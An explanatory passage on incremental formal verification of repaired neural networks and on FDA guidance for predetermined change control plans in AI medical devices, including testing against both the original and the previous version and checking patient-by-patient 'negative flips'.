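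Suppose a repair changes the score to 1.5 − 1.2a − b. An incremental verifier skips the failed estimate and goes straight to the split that worked. The lowest scores on the two sides of the split are now 0.3 and 0.5, so the property still holds. If the repair had raised the weight on a to 1.6, the verifier would have found a score of −0.1 at x = 1, which violates the property. In a real network, a proof may need thousands of splits, and finding good ones takes much of the time.

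*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) presents IVAN, a verifier that reuses the most helpful splits from the old proof. It was up to 43 times as fast as starting again, with a geometric mean speed-up of 2.4 times. *Incremental Satisfiability Modulo Theory for Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a related method and a limit on reusing proofs. If the repair changes the network's behaviour substantially, much of the old proof no longer applies, and checking it may even add work. Incremental verification should therefore suit methods like Arachne, which alter about ten weights, better than full retraining.

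### What US regulators recommend for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of an AI medical device can get permission for some updates in advance by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advises in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), that a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release those changes without a new submission for each. A repair for a fault that nobody foresaw may fall outside the plan.

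A 2022 law explicitly authorized the FDA to accept such plans. Other countries may follow. Al-Faruque (2026), in *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, reports that an international forum of device regulators finalized principles for such plans in August 2026.

FDA's testing advice is not binding, but it closely resembles the procedure above. The previous version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), recommends keeping test data away from the people who develop the model. Manufacturers who plan to reuse test data should explain how they will stop developers from learning too much about it. They should also set acceptance criteria in advance and evaluate the model on high-risk groups of patients. If a change fails the criteria because of a problem in the plan itself, they should record the failure and not release the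 change.

The tests should cover both the specifications the update is meant to improve and those it might accidentally affect. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* also lists this check in the 2025 version of the guidance, along with criteria for returning to the earlier model if an update goes wrong.

The FDA also recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the most recent version, which guards against gradual decline. Suppose a manufacturer allows each update to lose up to one percentage point of sensitivity, the share of real cases that the device detects. Five updates that each lose 0.8 points would all pass when compared with the previous version, but together they would lower sensitivity by 4 points.

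A manufacturer that follows this advice by comparing only totals could miss negative flips. Healthcare Dive describes one of the FDA's examples, an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient is becoming unstable. The manufacturer retrains it to give fewer false alarms without lowering its sensitivity. The new version could miss eight emergencies that the old one caught and still have the same sensitivity, as long as it caught eight that the old one missed. If the manufacturer compares the two versions patient by patient, a doctor can check whether the new misses have something in common.
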